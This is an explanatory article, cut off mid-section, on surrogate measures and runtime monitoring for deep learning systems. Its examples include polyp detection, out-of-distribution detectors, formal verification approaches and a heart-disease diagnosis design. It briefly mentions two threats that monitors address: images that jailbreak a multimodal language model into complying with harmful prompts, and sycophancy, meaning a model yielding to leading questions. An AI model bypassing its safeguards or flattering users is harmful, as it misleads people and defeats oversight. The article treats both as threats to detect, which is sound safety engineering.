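# Surrogate measures for requirements on deep learning systems

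## Requirements, monitors and surrogates

A surrogate measure is a quantity that engineers compute and monitor while a deep learning system runs, in place of a requirement they cannot check directly. Deep learning systems are built around neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values that developers fit to examples instead of writing rules. For example, a medical system might be required to diagnose as well as a trained clinician, while the surrogate might measure how much today's images differ from those used to fit the network. Most questions about surrogates concern how well the measure reflects the requirement.

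Monitoring programs as they run is an older practice than deep learning. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. They contrast it with model checking, in which an engineer builds a model of the system and examines all its possible executions in advance. Runtime verification covers only the executions that happen, but it needs no model and makes it possible to respond when something goes wrong.

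### A violation that a rule can decide

An array is a numbered row of storage slots. In the programming language Java, an array with *n* slots has the indices 0 to *n* − 1. Oracle's *Java Language Specification Third Edition* requires a check on every access at run time, and an index that is below zero or at least *n* triggers an error called an ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException. So a program that tries to access index 101 in an array of 101 slots unambiguously breaks the rule.

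This small check contains all the parts of runtime verification. The rule it checks is the *property*. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) defines a property as a set of traces, where a trace is the sequence of events that one run produces. Here each event is an access with an index *i* into an array of length *n*, and the property is the set of traces in which 0 ≤ *i* < *n* holds at every access. Checking the program means determining whether its trace belongs to that set.

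The *instrumentation* supplies the monitor with data. Bartocci and colleagues call it the "computational plumbing" between the running system and the analysis. In the array example, it delivers two integers, *i* and *n*. The *monitor* compares them and issues a *verdict*, which then leads to *feedback*. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) shows feedback as an arrow from the monitor back to the system. A verdict can raise an alert or start a fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of continuing as normal. In Java, the feedback is an exception, which passes control to an error handler if the programmer wrote one. The verdict does not determine the response, and other languages react differently to the same mistake. According to the Java Language Specification's *Chapter 11. Exceptions*, some terminate the program immediately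 and some allow an arbitrary reaction.

The violation in this example is exact, meaning that a rule can decide from the observed execution whether it happened. This lets Bartocci and colleagues treat a verdict as normally definite, with no need to retract it later, and hold that a monitor should flag a violation only when the system really violates the property.

Even an exact monitor can catch a violation of a rule of the form "this must never happen" but cannot certify, while the program is still running, that none will come. A million legal array accesses do not rule out an illegal one on the next line. Leucker and Schallhart therefore argue for a third verdict beside true and false, *inconclusive*, for executions that could still either satisfy or violate the requirement.

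### A network that finds polyps

Polyps are growths in the colon, some of which develop into cancer. Doctors look for them by colonoscopy, using a camera on a flexible tube, but they miss some. *A multi-center analysis of deep learning methods for video polyp detection* (Ghatwary, Chavarrias Solano and colleagues, 2026) cites miss rates between 6% and 41% for adenomas, a common type of polyp. Software that marks suspected polyps on the screen is already in clinical use. It uses a neural network that takes a video frame and returns either a box around each suspected polyp, with a confidence score, or a map that labels every pixel as polyp or background.

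Developers obtain such a network by *training*, without anyone writing down what a polyp looks like. They collect frames for which somebody has supplied the right answer, called the *label*. In the data of Ghatwary and colleagues, 3,290 frames from six centres carry expert annotations, and six senior gastroenterologists verified the outlines of the polyps. A training algorithm runs the network on a frame, measures the mismatch between the output and the label, and adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this many thousands of times.

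Where the confidence score comes from is easiest to see in a simplified network that only sorts frames into "polyp" and "no polyp". Its last layer yields one raw score per class, *z*₁ and *z*₂. The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

With raw scores of 2 for polyp and 0 for no polyp, the softmax outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12, and engineers commonly take the larger number as the network's *confidence*. The formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.88 are right 88% of the time, even though the two outputs add up to one, as probabilities do. They would also add up to one for a photograph of a street.

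A street scene is an extreme case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used in training and the data met in use. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, write it as

*P*_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*_test(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is an input, *y* its label and *P* the probability of meeting the pair. Shifts in practice are much less visible than a street in a colonoscopy. A different hospital or a different endoscope can be enough. The same group trained a network to outline polyps and counted an output as correct if its *intersection over union* with the label exceeded 0.5; that is the area shared by the predicted and the true outline, divided by the area the two cover together. On test images from the same source as the training data the network was right on 87% of images.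 On three other polyp collections it reached 74%, 71% and 33%.

The developers of that network could measure the drop because the other collections came with labels, but there are no labels during an actual colonoscopy. Providing them would require a gastroenterologist to outline every polyp in every frame as the camera moved, which would make the network unnecessary. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report that labels are often unavailable at run time across the field, so engineers use shifts in the data as a proxy for how well the model performs.

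### What stands in for the requirement

Suppose a hospital asks that the network find polyps as reliably as an experienced endoscopist, and an engineer tries to build a monitor for this like the array check. The engineer can read the pixels, the network's internal values and its outputs, but has no rule comparable to 0 ≤ *i* < *n* for deciding from them whether the requirement is met.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue that violations of a deep learning system's requirements cannot in general be characterised precisely, whereas failures in conventional software may be fairly straightforward to describe. They conclude that developers need "sufficiently expressive surrogates" for each requirement, and that building these surrogates is part of building the instrumentation. They intend this to apply to fairness, safety, privacy and other requirements as well as correctness.

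The word "general" allows for requirements that a monitor can check exactly, such as that a polyp detector's predicted box lies inside the frame, which takes four comparisons. The claim concerns the requirements people actually care about, such as that the box contains a polyp. It is a premise of the framework rather than a finding, since the paper reviews existing methods and sketches a design for a diagnostic system but reports no experiments of its own. The paper also does not define "sufficiently expressive". A reasonable reading is that the surrogate must take noticeably different values when the requirement holds and when it fails, often enough to be worth acting on.

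For the polyp network, one candidate is a distance between encodings. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, its *encoding*, and similar images tend to have similar encodings. The instrumentation computes the distance from the current frame's encoding to the nearest encoding in the training data. If this distance exceeds a *threshold* that the engineer fixes beforehand, the monitor's verdict is an alarm, and the fallback could be a message telling the endoscopist not to rely on the software for now. Methods of this kind, which flag inputs unlike the training data, are called *out-of-distribution detectors*.

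Such a monitor can miss real events and flag non-events. The *true positive rate* is the share of real events that it flags, and the *true negative rate* is the share of non-events that it does not flag. The event here is a shift, so "positive" refers to a shift and not to a polyp. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms, which raises the true negative rate and lowers the true positive rate. The *balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates, and random guessing scores 0.5.

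In their 2025 follow-up study, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compared five such detectors on polyp images. The encoding distance had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.75, followed by a method based on the raw scores, at 0.74. The other three scored between 0.55 and 0.59, not much better than chance.

A monitor with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.7 would average 0.75. If 100 of 1,000 frames came from a shift, it would flag 80 of them, along with 270 of the 900 ordinary frames. Fewer than one in four of its 350 alarms would be genuine, and an endoscopist might well stop looking at them.

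A better detector would solve only part of this problem, because shift is not the same as error. On the collection where the network scored 71%, even a perfect shift detector would raise an alarm for every image, although the network outlined most of the polyps acceptably. On the familiar test images it would raise no alarms, even for the 13% that the network got wrong. It would therefore be a mediocre guide to whether the output a doctor sees is right. A monitor that checks an array index doesn't have this second problem, because it reads the same quantity that the rule is about.

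### Four things a surrogate is not

Several familiar quantities resemble a surrogate until one asks what it takes to compute them.

A **test metric**, such as intersection over union, measures how well a network performs on labelled examples. Ghatwary and colleagues ranked polyp detectors partly by average precision, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of true polyps that the network finds. The best team's average over a range of overlap thresholds was 0.334. Computing a test metric requires an expert's outline to compare against, so it is no longer available once the system is in use. It also describes a fixed set of images, whereas a surrogate can change with each frame. The 87% that a developer measured on familiar data stays the same even when the next patient's frames resemble the collection on which the network scored 33%. Developers still need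 test metrics, computed on labelled data, to find out whether a surrogate tracks performance.

The **training loss** is the mismatch that the training algorithm reduces. A common form is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.13 if the frame contains a polyp and about 2.1 if it does not, so the label is needed to know which value applies. Statisticians call cross-entropy a "surrogate loss", in a different sense of "surrogate", because it stands in for the number of errors, which changes in jumps and gives the algorithm no slope to follow. Such a loss and a monitoring surrogate are both substitutes, but training reduces the loss directly, whereas engineers measure the distance in the polyp monitor on a network that is already trained. An estimate of the loss made from the image alone could serve as a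 monitoring surrogate, because it needs no label.

The resemblance to a **test oracle** is closer. In software testing, an oracle is a component that decides whether the output for a given input is correct. Leucker and Schallhart observe that runtime verification is in essence a form of testing with an oracle, and this is true of the array check, where the monitor can determine whether the requirement is violated. For the polyp network, the oracle would be something like a panel of gastroenterologists who review each frame. A surrogate cannot determine whether the output is correct. Even when the monitor is working properly, the surrogate can be high on a frame that the network handles well and low on one where it misses a polyp. A monitor that uses a surrogate therefore cannot be required to flag only real violations, and has to be judged by its error rates instead.

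A **surrogate model**, unlike a surrogate measure, imitates a whole system. Engineers build one when the original is slow or expensive, for example to approximate a long physical simulation quickly. One team in the polyp challenge did something similar when it trained a small "student" network on what two "teacher" networks had learned, to get results in real time. The student's output is another map of where the polyps are, which doesn't show whether the map is right. A monitor could still run student and teacher on the same frame and measure how far their maps differ. That difference would be a surrogate measure because it can be computed without labels, but it would miss every polyp that both networks miss.

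## Why a neural network's failures cannot be stated exactly

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assume that engineers cannot, in general, state exactly what violates a deep learning system's requirements. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, similarly lists "specifications that are inherently difficult to pin down" among the ways these systems differ from ordinary programs. *Safe AI* (2022) takes the opposite view, that runtime verification needs no adaptation to learned components.

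Much of this disagreement arises because each side has different requirements in mind. A typical rule in *Safe AI* is that the system must perform an action within a set number of seconds of some event. A monitor can check this from a timestamped log of events and actions, whether a network or a handwritten program chose the action. But if the event is "a pedestrian steps into the road", the monitor has to recognise pedestrians to know when the time limit starts.

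### Four obstacles to an exact rule

Here, *o* stands for everything a monitor can read while the system runs: the input, the network's internal values and its output. Stating a violation exactly requires a rule *r* that, given *o*, returns "violated" in exactly the cases where the system fails the requirement. According to *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), an unambiguous specification of this kind is the first step in building any runtime monitor. For the array, *o* is the pair (*i*, *n*) and *r* compares the two. Four things can prevent anyone from supplying *r* for a neural network.

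A requirement is *inexpressible* when nobody can write *r*, even though *o* contains the information *r* would need. A person can usually tell from a camera image whether it shows a pedestrian. Yet, as *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out, no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, let alone one that covers every kind of weather, light and camera angle. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives a reason to expect this. A formal pixel-level description of stop signs could itself serve as the detector, so nobody would need to train a network.

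The argument that a network's failures cannot be stated exactly rests on the assumption that checking an answer is as hard as finding it. This is about right for perception, since the network and its monitor would both have to work out whether there is a stop sign. It is wrong for some other tasks. For example, if a network proposed two factors of a large number, a monitor could multiply them and compare the result with that number. So failures often cannot be stated exactly when networks are used to recognise things, but this doesn't follow merely from using a network.

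A requirement is *unobservable* when *o* does not contain the information needed to tell whether the requirement is met. Suppose a bank wants its network to approve only applicants who will repay. This rule is easy to write, but two applicants can submit identical forms and only one of them repay. The same *o* then goes with a violation in one case and with none in the other, so no rule, handwritten or learned, can tell them apart when the bank decides. If the bank turns an applicant away, it never learns whether they would have repaid. The polyp network's monitor has both problems, since it has neither labels nor a rule for the pixels, and solving either would be enough.

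Other requirements are *statistical*, meaning that they concern a rate over many cases. If a hospital requires that the network miss at most 5% of polyps, one missed polyp is not a violation. Even with labels, a short run of cases is weak evidence of whether the network meets the requirement. A network with a true miss rate of 5% will miss three or more out of 20 polyps about 8% of the time, so a monitor that raised an alarm at three misses would sometimes raise a false alarm about a network that meets the requirement.

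Finally, a requirement is *contested* when the people concerned disagree about what would violate it. Xie and colleagues give an exact formula for one kind of fairness, which requires the network to return the same output for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. For a network that reads application forms, a monitor could check this by changing that one entry and running the network again. An applicant might still object that a postcode carries much of the same information, or want equal error rates between groups instead, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible. People can also disagree about labels. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that have different labels but look alike even to people.

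The obstacles fall differently on different requirements, including requirements of the same general kind:

| Requirement | Inexpressible | Unobservable | Statistical | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: this box contains a polyp | Yes | Yes | No | Where experts disagree |
| Correctness: the network misses at most 5% of polyps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where experts disagree |
| Fairness: changing only the sensitive feature leaves the decision the same | No | No | No | Yes |
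| Fairness: error rates are equal between groups | Depends on the task | Until outcomes arrive | Yes | Yes |
| Safety: the car keeps two metres from any object | No | Not if sensors measure distance | No | Little |
| Safety: the car brakes for every pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
| Safety: the car crashes less often than human drivers | No | No | Yes | Which drivers, on which roads |

Whether a monitor can be exact depends more on how a requirement is worded than on whether it concerns correctness, fairness or safety.

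### Examples in place of a rule

Developers who cannot write the rule supply labelled examples instead. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that these examples are not a specification, because a specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs. A training set, they say, covers only its own members, may not represent the conditions of use, and often contains few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. They also went through the software part of ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, requirement by requirement. The standard assumes a complete specification. Without one, they calculate, about half of its verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each, no longer apply.

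Examples also do not determine which network the developer gets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out test data. They trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Networks with nearly equal test scores behaved differently under changed conditions, for example on retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

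These experiments are several years old, but the reason for the result still applies: a finite set of examples doesn't determine what a network does on other inputs. A surrogate used for monitoring may therefore track one network's errors but not those of its replacement, even if both have the same test score. An engineer who retrains the network has to check the surrogate again.

### Rules that cover part of the requirement

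Researchers who want exact statements about networks have often settled for a narrower property. The most studied is *robustness* around a data point. Take an image *x*\*, a measure of distance *d* and a small number *ε*. The network *f* is robust at *x*\* if, for every image *x*,

*d*(*x*\*, *x*) ≤ *ε* implies *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*).

To prove that no small change to a given image changes the network's answer, a verification program translates the network and the negation of this property into constraints and searches for an image that satisfies them all. If none exists, the program has proved the property for infinitely many images at once.

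The weakness is that the changes have to be small. Geng and colleagues measured distance on MNIST by the largest change to any single pixel. The largest *ε* in a 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit were further apart than that. Neighbourhoods of this size around the training images covered none of the test images. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, because the formula holds even if the network misreads *x*\* and every image near it in the same way.

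Salay and Czarnecki propose writing down whatever part of the requirement one can. For a classifier that answers yes or no to the question of whether an image shows a pedestrian, a *necessary condition* is one that holds for every yes. Their example is that the object is less than 8 feet tall. A *sufficient condition* guarantees a yes, such as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. Someone in a wheelchair does not fit this description but is still a pedestrian, so the condition is not necessary. An *invariant* is a change *g* to the image *I* that must leave the answer of the classifier *F* alone:

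*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*)

Moving the image's content one pixel to the right is an example. While the system runs, a monitor can check the output against these conditions and treat a breach as a fault.

The invariant is easy to check, because the monitor only has to shift the image, run the network again and compare the results. But a network that never detects anybody always passes this check. The description of the body is harder to check, because the monitor needs a definition of "leg" in terms of pixels, and a leg is no easier to define than a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. They suggest a more visual specification language, in which a body is a flexible wire frame of parts, but concede that such models are still partly trained from examples. Height is easier to check because a sensor can measure it. A monitor that rejects any "pedestrian" over 8 feet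 tall would seldom be wrong, but it would catch only the most absurd errors.

### Borrowing the right answer

With a simulator, the developer knows the right answer before the image exists. Girard-Satabin and colleagues make use of this in CAMUS, their framework for specifying perception systems. A simulator is a function *g* that takes a list of settings *s*, such as the number and positions of pedestrians and the weather, and produces an image *g*(*s*). A perception network *p* has to recover the settings from the image. The requirement that nobody could write for photographs then becomes an inequality:

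‖*s* − *p*(*g*(*s*))‖ ≤ *ε* for every *s*

A proof of this inequality would cover every scene the simulator can produce, including scenes that nobody has ever rendered.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a test case in which the images are small black-and-white grids, each white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must signal a change of direction if any obstacle lies in the bottom half. They claim in their abstract that they verified this network, but in the experiments section they defer the results to a later version. Even with results, the example would have been a weak test of the idea, since a one-line program can check whether the bottom half contains a white pixel. They acknowledge that the method cannot handle realistic simulators until someone can describe those simulators in logic.

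One way around that difficulty is to train the simulator too. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, studied a network that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marker. They collected 10,000 images from a driving simulator and reduced each to 16 × 16 pixels. They used these to train a second network, the *decoder*, to generate the image for a given distance and viewing angle. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. For each cell, the verification program would return a proof that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the truth, a counterexample, or no result. They describe the guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", so it applies to real images only to the extent that the decoder reproduces them accurately.

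Both methods depend on knowing the settings, which is possible before deployment. On a real road, *s* is unknown and the monitor has only the pixels. An engineer could use the proofs to decide whether to deploy a network, but the proofs don't give a runtime monitor anything to compare with the output.

Xie and colleagues take an approach that does carry over to live images. They train a separate *specification network* *g* to recognise stop signs, and then require of the driving network *f* that

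if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".

This rule is an exact statement about two networks, and existing verification programs can process it with modest changes. In a simplified test, whenever the specification network recognised a particular class of image, the other network had to return that class. The networks were very small, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 × 16 pixels. For the digit networks, the verifier found a counterexample in every case where it finished. It proved the rule for all the traffic-sign networks, which Xie and colleagues suspect was due to the low resolution of the images.

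A proof of this kind shows that one network's outputs are consistent with another's. If the specification network fails to detect a faded stop sign, the rule holds whatever the car does, and if it never detects a stop sign, the rule holds for every input. Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different design, to avoid errors that both networks share. This makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out. They also use a specification network to restrict a rule to inputs that resemble the training data, although the term "out of distribution" is ambiguous.

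If the second network ran on live camera frames, it would be a surrogate measure, and the monitor's result would be wrong about the road whenever the network's output for a frame was wrong. The specification is exact only because it uses a learned approximation in place of the part that nobody could write down.

### A rule about the network's own workings

Geng and colleagues look for the rule inside the network. A *neuron* is one of the network's computing units, and in the networks they study, it is active on an input if its output is positive. For each digit, they run its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is active. Neurons active on at least a share *δ* of the images go into a set *A*, and those active on at most a share 1 − *δ* go into a set *D*. The pair (*A*, *D*) is the digit's *neural activation pattern*. An image follows the pattern if every neuron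 in *A* is active on it and no neuron in *D* is.

With *δ* = 0.99, the verifier proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 followed the pattern, or 84%. This figure is for the digit 1 alone, although the abstract gives it for MNIST as a whole. Adding up the counts for all ten digits gives 78%. The digit 8 has the lowest share, at 71%. With *δ* = 1.0, nearly all images of a 1 follow the pattern, but so do eight images of other digits. With *δ* = 0.90, no image of another digit follows it, but only 126 of the 1,135 images of a 1 do.

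This is much better coverage than robustness achieves, and the monitor needs only the activations, which the network computes anyway. However, the verifier proved only that the network *outputs* 1 on these inputs, not that each input is a picture of a 1. The pattern summarises how the network behaves on its training data, so it could also cover an unusual 7 that the network misclassifies as a 1. As with any surrogate, the evidence that images following the pattern are 1s comes from counting labelled test images.

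### Moving the requirement to the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that engineers may not need to specify the network at all and can instead specify what the complete system must do, for example that a car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This rule does not mention pedestrians, pixels or learning. For the network itself, Seshia and colleagues think an inexact, "likely" specification could be enough, and recommend specifications that measure how well a requirement is met instead of giving a plain true or false.

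A rule about the whole system, such as the distance a car must keep, is a good alternative to stating the network's failures exactly, where one is available. The monitor still has to measure the distance. If it uses a ranging sensor, the check is as exact as the sensor. If it uses another neural network to estimate the distance from camera images, that network's failures can't be stated exactly either. Outside driving, there may be no suitable rule that can be checked in time to be useful. A hospital ultimately cares about whether a patient develops cancer, which could take years to find out.

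Salay and Czarnecki describe a related approach, replacing a requirement with a stricter one that somebody can write down. For example, if a car must avoid all objects rather than just pedestrians, it only has to tell objects from empty space and doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. However, the car will then be unnecessarily cautious, such as by braking for a cardboard box.

Exact rules work best when a network's inputs are measurements whose meaning engineers have already fixed. Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs describe the presence and position of an intruding aircraft, and its outputs are commands to the unmanned aircraft. Engineers can write safety properties as inequalities between such numbers, and an earlier team had proved several for a neural network that implements the system. A monitor could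 evaluate formulas over physical signals like these during flight. The network is a small controller that doesn't have to detect the intruder itself, because sensors and radio messages provide that information.

More recent work joins an exact requirement on the system to a statistical description of the network. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, analyse an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using Boeing's TaxiNet, a network that estimates the aircraft's heading from camera images. The violation is simple to state: the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. They treat the network as a table of probabilities. If *C*(*s*, *y*) counts how often the network returned estimate *y* when the true state was *s*, the model assigns that estimate the probability

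*C*(*s*, *y*) / Σ *C*(*s*, *y*′),

where the sum runs over all possible estimates *y*′. Combined with a model of the steering and the aircraft's motion, the table yields a probability of leaving the permitted area.

Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each condition because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give about 73%, a figure that fits neither condition. The calculation is exact given the tables, but the tables come from labelled images recorded in advance, and the result is a probability of failure. On any given evening, a monitor still has to check whether the conditions match one of the tables.

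### People as the standard

If nobody can say what a correct answer is, we can still require the system to do as well as people. Berry argues in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that a specification for such a task has to combine measures of performance, criteria for acceptable values, and enough information about the context to judge them. He uses *recall*, the share of correct items that the system finds, and *precision*, the share of its returned items that are correct. Several experts do the same task, and their average scores become the "humanly achievable" values used as the standard.

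Berry imagines a network that searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, and 190 of these contain one. Its recall is 190/200, or 95%, and its precision is 190/400, or 47.5%. If the purpose is to collect training images, this may be acceptable, because people can check 400 images and discard the wrong ones faster than they could search 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same precision would cause constant needless stops and risk rear-end collisions. Because the same scores can be adequate in one setting and unacceptable in the other, Berry concludes that deciding whether a system meets its specification takes engineering judgement and has no simple yes-or-no answer.

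Berry's specification addresses the statistical obstacle but largely leaves the others. Recall and precision are test metrics, so a hospital can use the specification to decide whether to accept a system, but a monitor cannot use it to detect whether a particular output is wrong. The human standard can also be imprecise, because published miss rates for adenomas vary so widely that a network that equals "a doctor" could be excellent or poor.

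### What engineers report

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners about critical systems that use machine learning, mainly in cars and telecommunications. It sorts their answers into 17 challenges in six groups. Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for a runtime check and were unclear about how a network's confidence relates to its correctness. Requirements on the training data were also imprecise. One interviewee asked "What does that mean?" about their team's agreement to collect images under varying weather conditions.

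Some of the difficulties came from suppliers, hardware and safety standards rather than from the nature of neural networks. Four interviewees could see only the network's inputs and outputs, and one of them said the supplier would not disclose the details. A monitor based on activation patterns would be impossible in that case, however well it worked in the laboratory. Others cited the limited computing power in a car, or safety standards that regulate the development process but give no acceptable failure rates for software. Heyn and colleagues found interviewees through contacts at five companies, so the interviews show that these problems occur in practice but not how common they are.

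## Deriving a surrogate and judging whether it is good enough

Engineers who are unsure what a runtime check should measure can start from a five-step procedure by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues. It begins with the requirements and ends with logs from the running system. The engineer derives the surrogate halfway through, when designing the monitors.

### From a requirement to a monitor

The engineer starts by writing down the requirements and the property that each belongs to, such as correctness or fairness. Words are enough at this stage, although a number makes the later steps easier to check. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, state reliability as a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the network is wrong about an input drawn at random from those it meets in use:

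pfd = Σ *O*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*)]

*O*(*x*) is the probability that the network receives input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the network's answer, and *y*(*x*) is the right answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. The requirement "diagnose as well as a trained clinician" then becomes an upper limit on this sum. A network's performance can get worse even when the network itself hasn't changed, because a change in a hospital's patients changes *O*.

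The engineer next traces the *data paths*, which include the inputs, the users' prompts, the outputs, any explanations, and the intermediate results that one network passes to another. The engineer lists the threats on each path and treats the path as critical if any of those threats could break a requirement. Monitoring only the critical paths saves computing power, because a data source that is unlikely to contain anything private doesn't need a privacy monitor. Some threats involve two paths at once. For example, certain images can make a language model that accepts images comply with a harmful prompt that its safeguards would otherwise block, so both the image and the prompt need monitoring.

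For each threat on a critical path, the engineer then designs a monitor that measures a sign of the threat, such as the distance between a new image and the training images. This measurement is the surrogate. It can mislead because the threat may be present without affecting the system's answer, or because the system may fail for a reason that nobody listed.

Surrogates can also come from the requirements that developers place on training data. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a minimum brightness that makes an object visible in an image. A monitor can compute the average brightness of each live image and raise an alarm when it falls below that minimum. This gives the engineer both a surrogate and a threshold, but only for conditions that somebody thought to write down. Heyn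 and colleagues also asked six requirements specialists whether their field should provide methods for identifying the conditions for runtime checks. All six agreed, four of them strongly, which suggests that they don't think such methods exist yet.

In the fourth step, the engineer tests and tunes the monitors. In the fifth, the system goes into use and keeps logs, so engineers can study the failures the monitors missed and recalibrate the monitors at set intervals.

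These logs may be less informative than the engineers hope. A clinician reviews each case that triggers an alarm and finds out whether the alarm was justified. But usually nobody reviews the outputs the monitor accepts, so missed failures look like successes in the log. A hospital could address this by also having a clinician review a small random sample of the accepted cases.

### A support system for heart disease

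Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a design for a system that helps diagnose heart disease. Its central component is LLaVA-Med, a biomedical language model that can also read images. It receives patient records, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, ultrasound images of the heart and a clinician's prompts. It returns a diagnosis, an initial prognosis and, if necessary, a suggested treatment.

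The table below lists three of the design's seven requirements. The paper names a type of monitor for each, and the last column gives what such a monitor would plausibly measure.

| Requirement | Threat | Data path | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: diagnoses are right about as often as a trained clinician's | Distribution shift; incomplete data; leading prompts | All data sources | Distance from the training data; number of missing or invalid entries; signs that the model is merely agreeing with the clinician |
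| Fairness: outputs do not depend on non-causal properties such as race or income | Unfair outcomes | LLaVA-Med's outputs | Change in the output when only such a property changes |
| Safety: the system raises an alert when a treatment plan is risky | Treatments that interact badly with the patient's history or medication | LLaVA-Med's outputs | Known side effects and interactions, looked up in a database |

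Each surrogate for correctness corresponds to one of the threats. None would flag a complete record of a fairly typical patient whose disease is hard to recognise.

The fairness check works like the one for application forms. The monitor changes an entry such as race and runs LLaVA-Med again. It does not change the ultrasound images, so the check cannot detect bias that comes from them.

Of the three, the safety check is the closest to an exact rule, because an engineer can look up whether two drugs are known to interact. However, a harmless treatment for the wrong disease would pass it.

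Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did not test this architecture. They use published results for the individual monitors to argue that the system would be significantly more robust, safe and trustworthy than one without monitors, and say that a full assessment would require integration testing, ideally in a field study. The argument is weak even if every monitor works as well as published, because false alarms add up. If the system has ten monitors that make mistakes independently, and each passes 95% of sound cases, only about 60% of sound cases (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten. Clinicians would have to redo about four in ten sound diagnoses by hand.

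### Threats without a monitor

The same paper surveys the monitors that other researchers have proposed. Its table has 26 rows, each for one property of one kind of data, and a question mark where Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues could not find a suitable monitor. Eleven rows have a question mark:

| Kind of data | Rows | Properties with a question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Images and video | 7 | Fairness (next to a survey of fairness tests); compliance |
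| Text | 7 | Robustness; privacy; explainability; compliance |
| Audio | 5 | Robustness; privacy; compliance |
| Signals, such as heart recordings | 3 | Privacy |
| Tables | 4 | Explainability |

"Compliance" here means respecting intellectual property, and it has a question mark wherever it appears. The threat listed under explainability for text is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to give in to a user who asks leading questions or keeps contradicting it.

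Two of the gaps for text, sycophancy and privacy, may be smaller than the table suggests. For the heart-disease system, the same paper cites a 2024 work on detectors for language models as a source of monitors for both. The match for privacy is only partial. The privacy threat in the survey is model inversion, an attack that recovers confidential training data from a model, and a filter that looks for personal details in an output may not detect it.

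Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did not fill the gaps in their follow-up study. They tested only detectors of distribution shift in images and still described detectors for privacy and fairness as little studied for visual networks.

A problem may remain unsolved even if its row has no question mark. Correctness has an entry for all five kinds of data, but the entry for tables is a *data linter*, a program that looks for missing or invalid values. A network can still misjudge a record whose values are all present and valid. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that researchers do not yet know how widely the listed methods work, and that critics have disputed the reported accuracy of many detectors of adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to fool the network.

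### What "sufficiently expressive" could mean

After finding a candidate surrogate, an engineer must decide whether it is "sufficiently expressive". The phrase has no agreed definition and can be made precise in at least four reasonable ways. A surrogate can satisfy one of these interpretations and fail another.

The simplest is that the surrogate *separates* failures from successes. To test this, an engineer collects labelled cases and calculates how often a randomly chosen failure has a higher surrogate value than a randomly chosen success:

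*A* = P(*S*_failure > *S*_success)

An *A* of 0.5 means the surrogate is no better than chance at telling failures from successes, and 1 means every failure has a higher surrogate value than every success. Suppose three failures have the values 5, 7 and 9, and two successes have the values 2 and 6. The failure has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so *A* is about 0.83. The engineer doesn't need to choose a threshold for this test.

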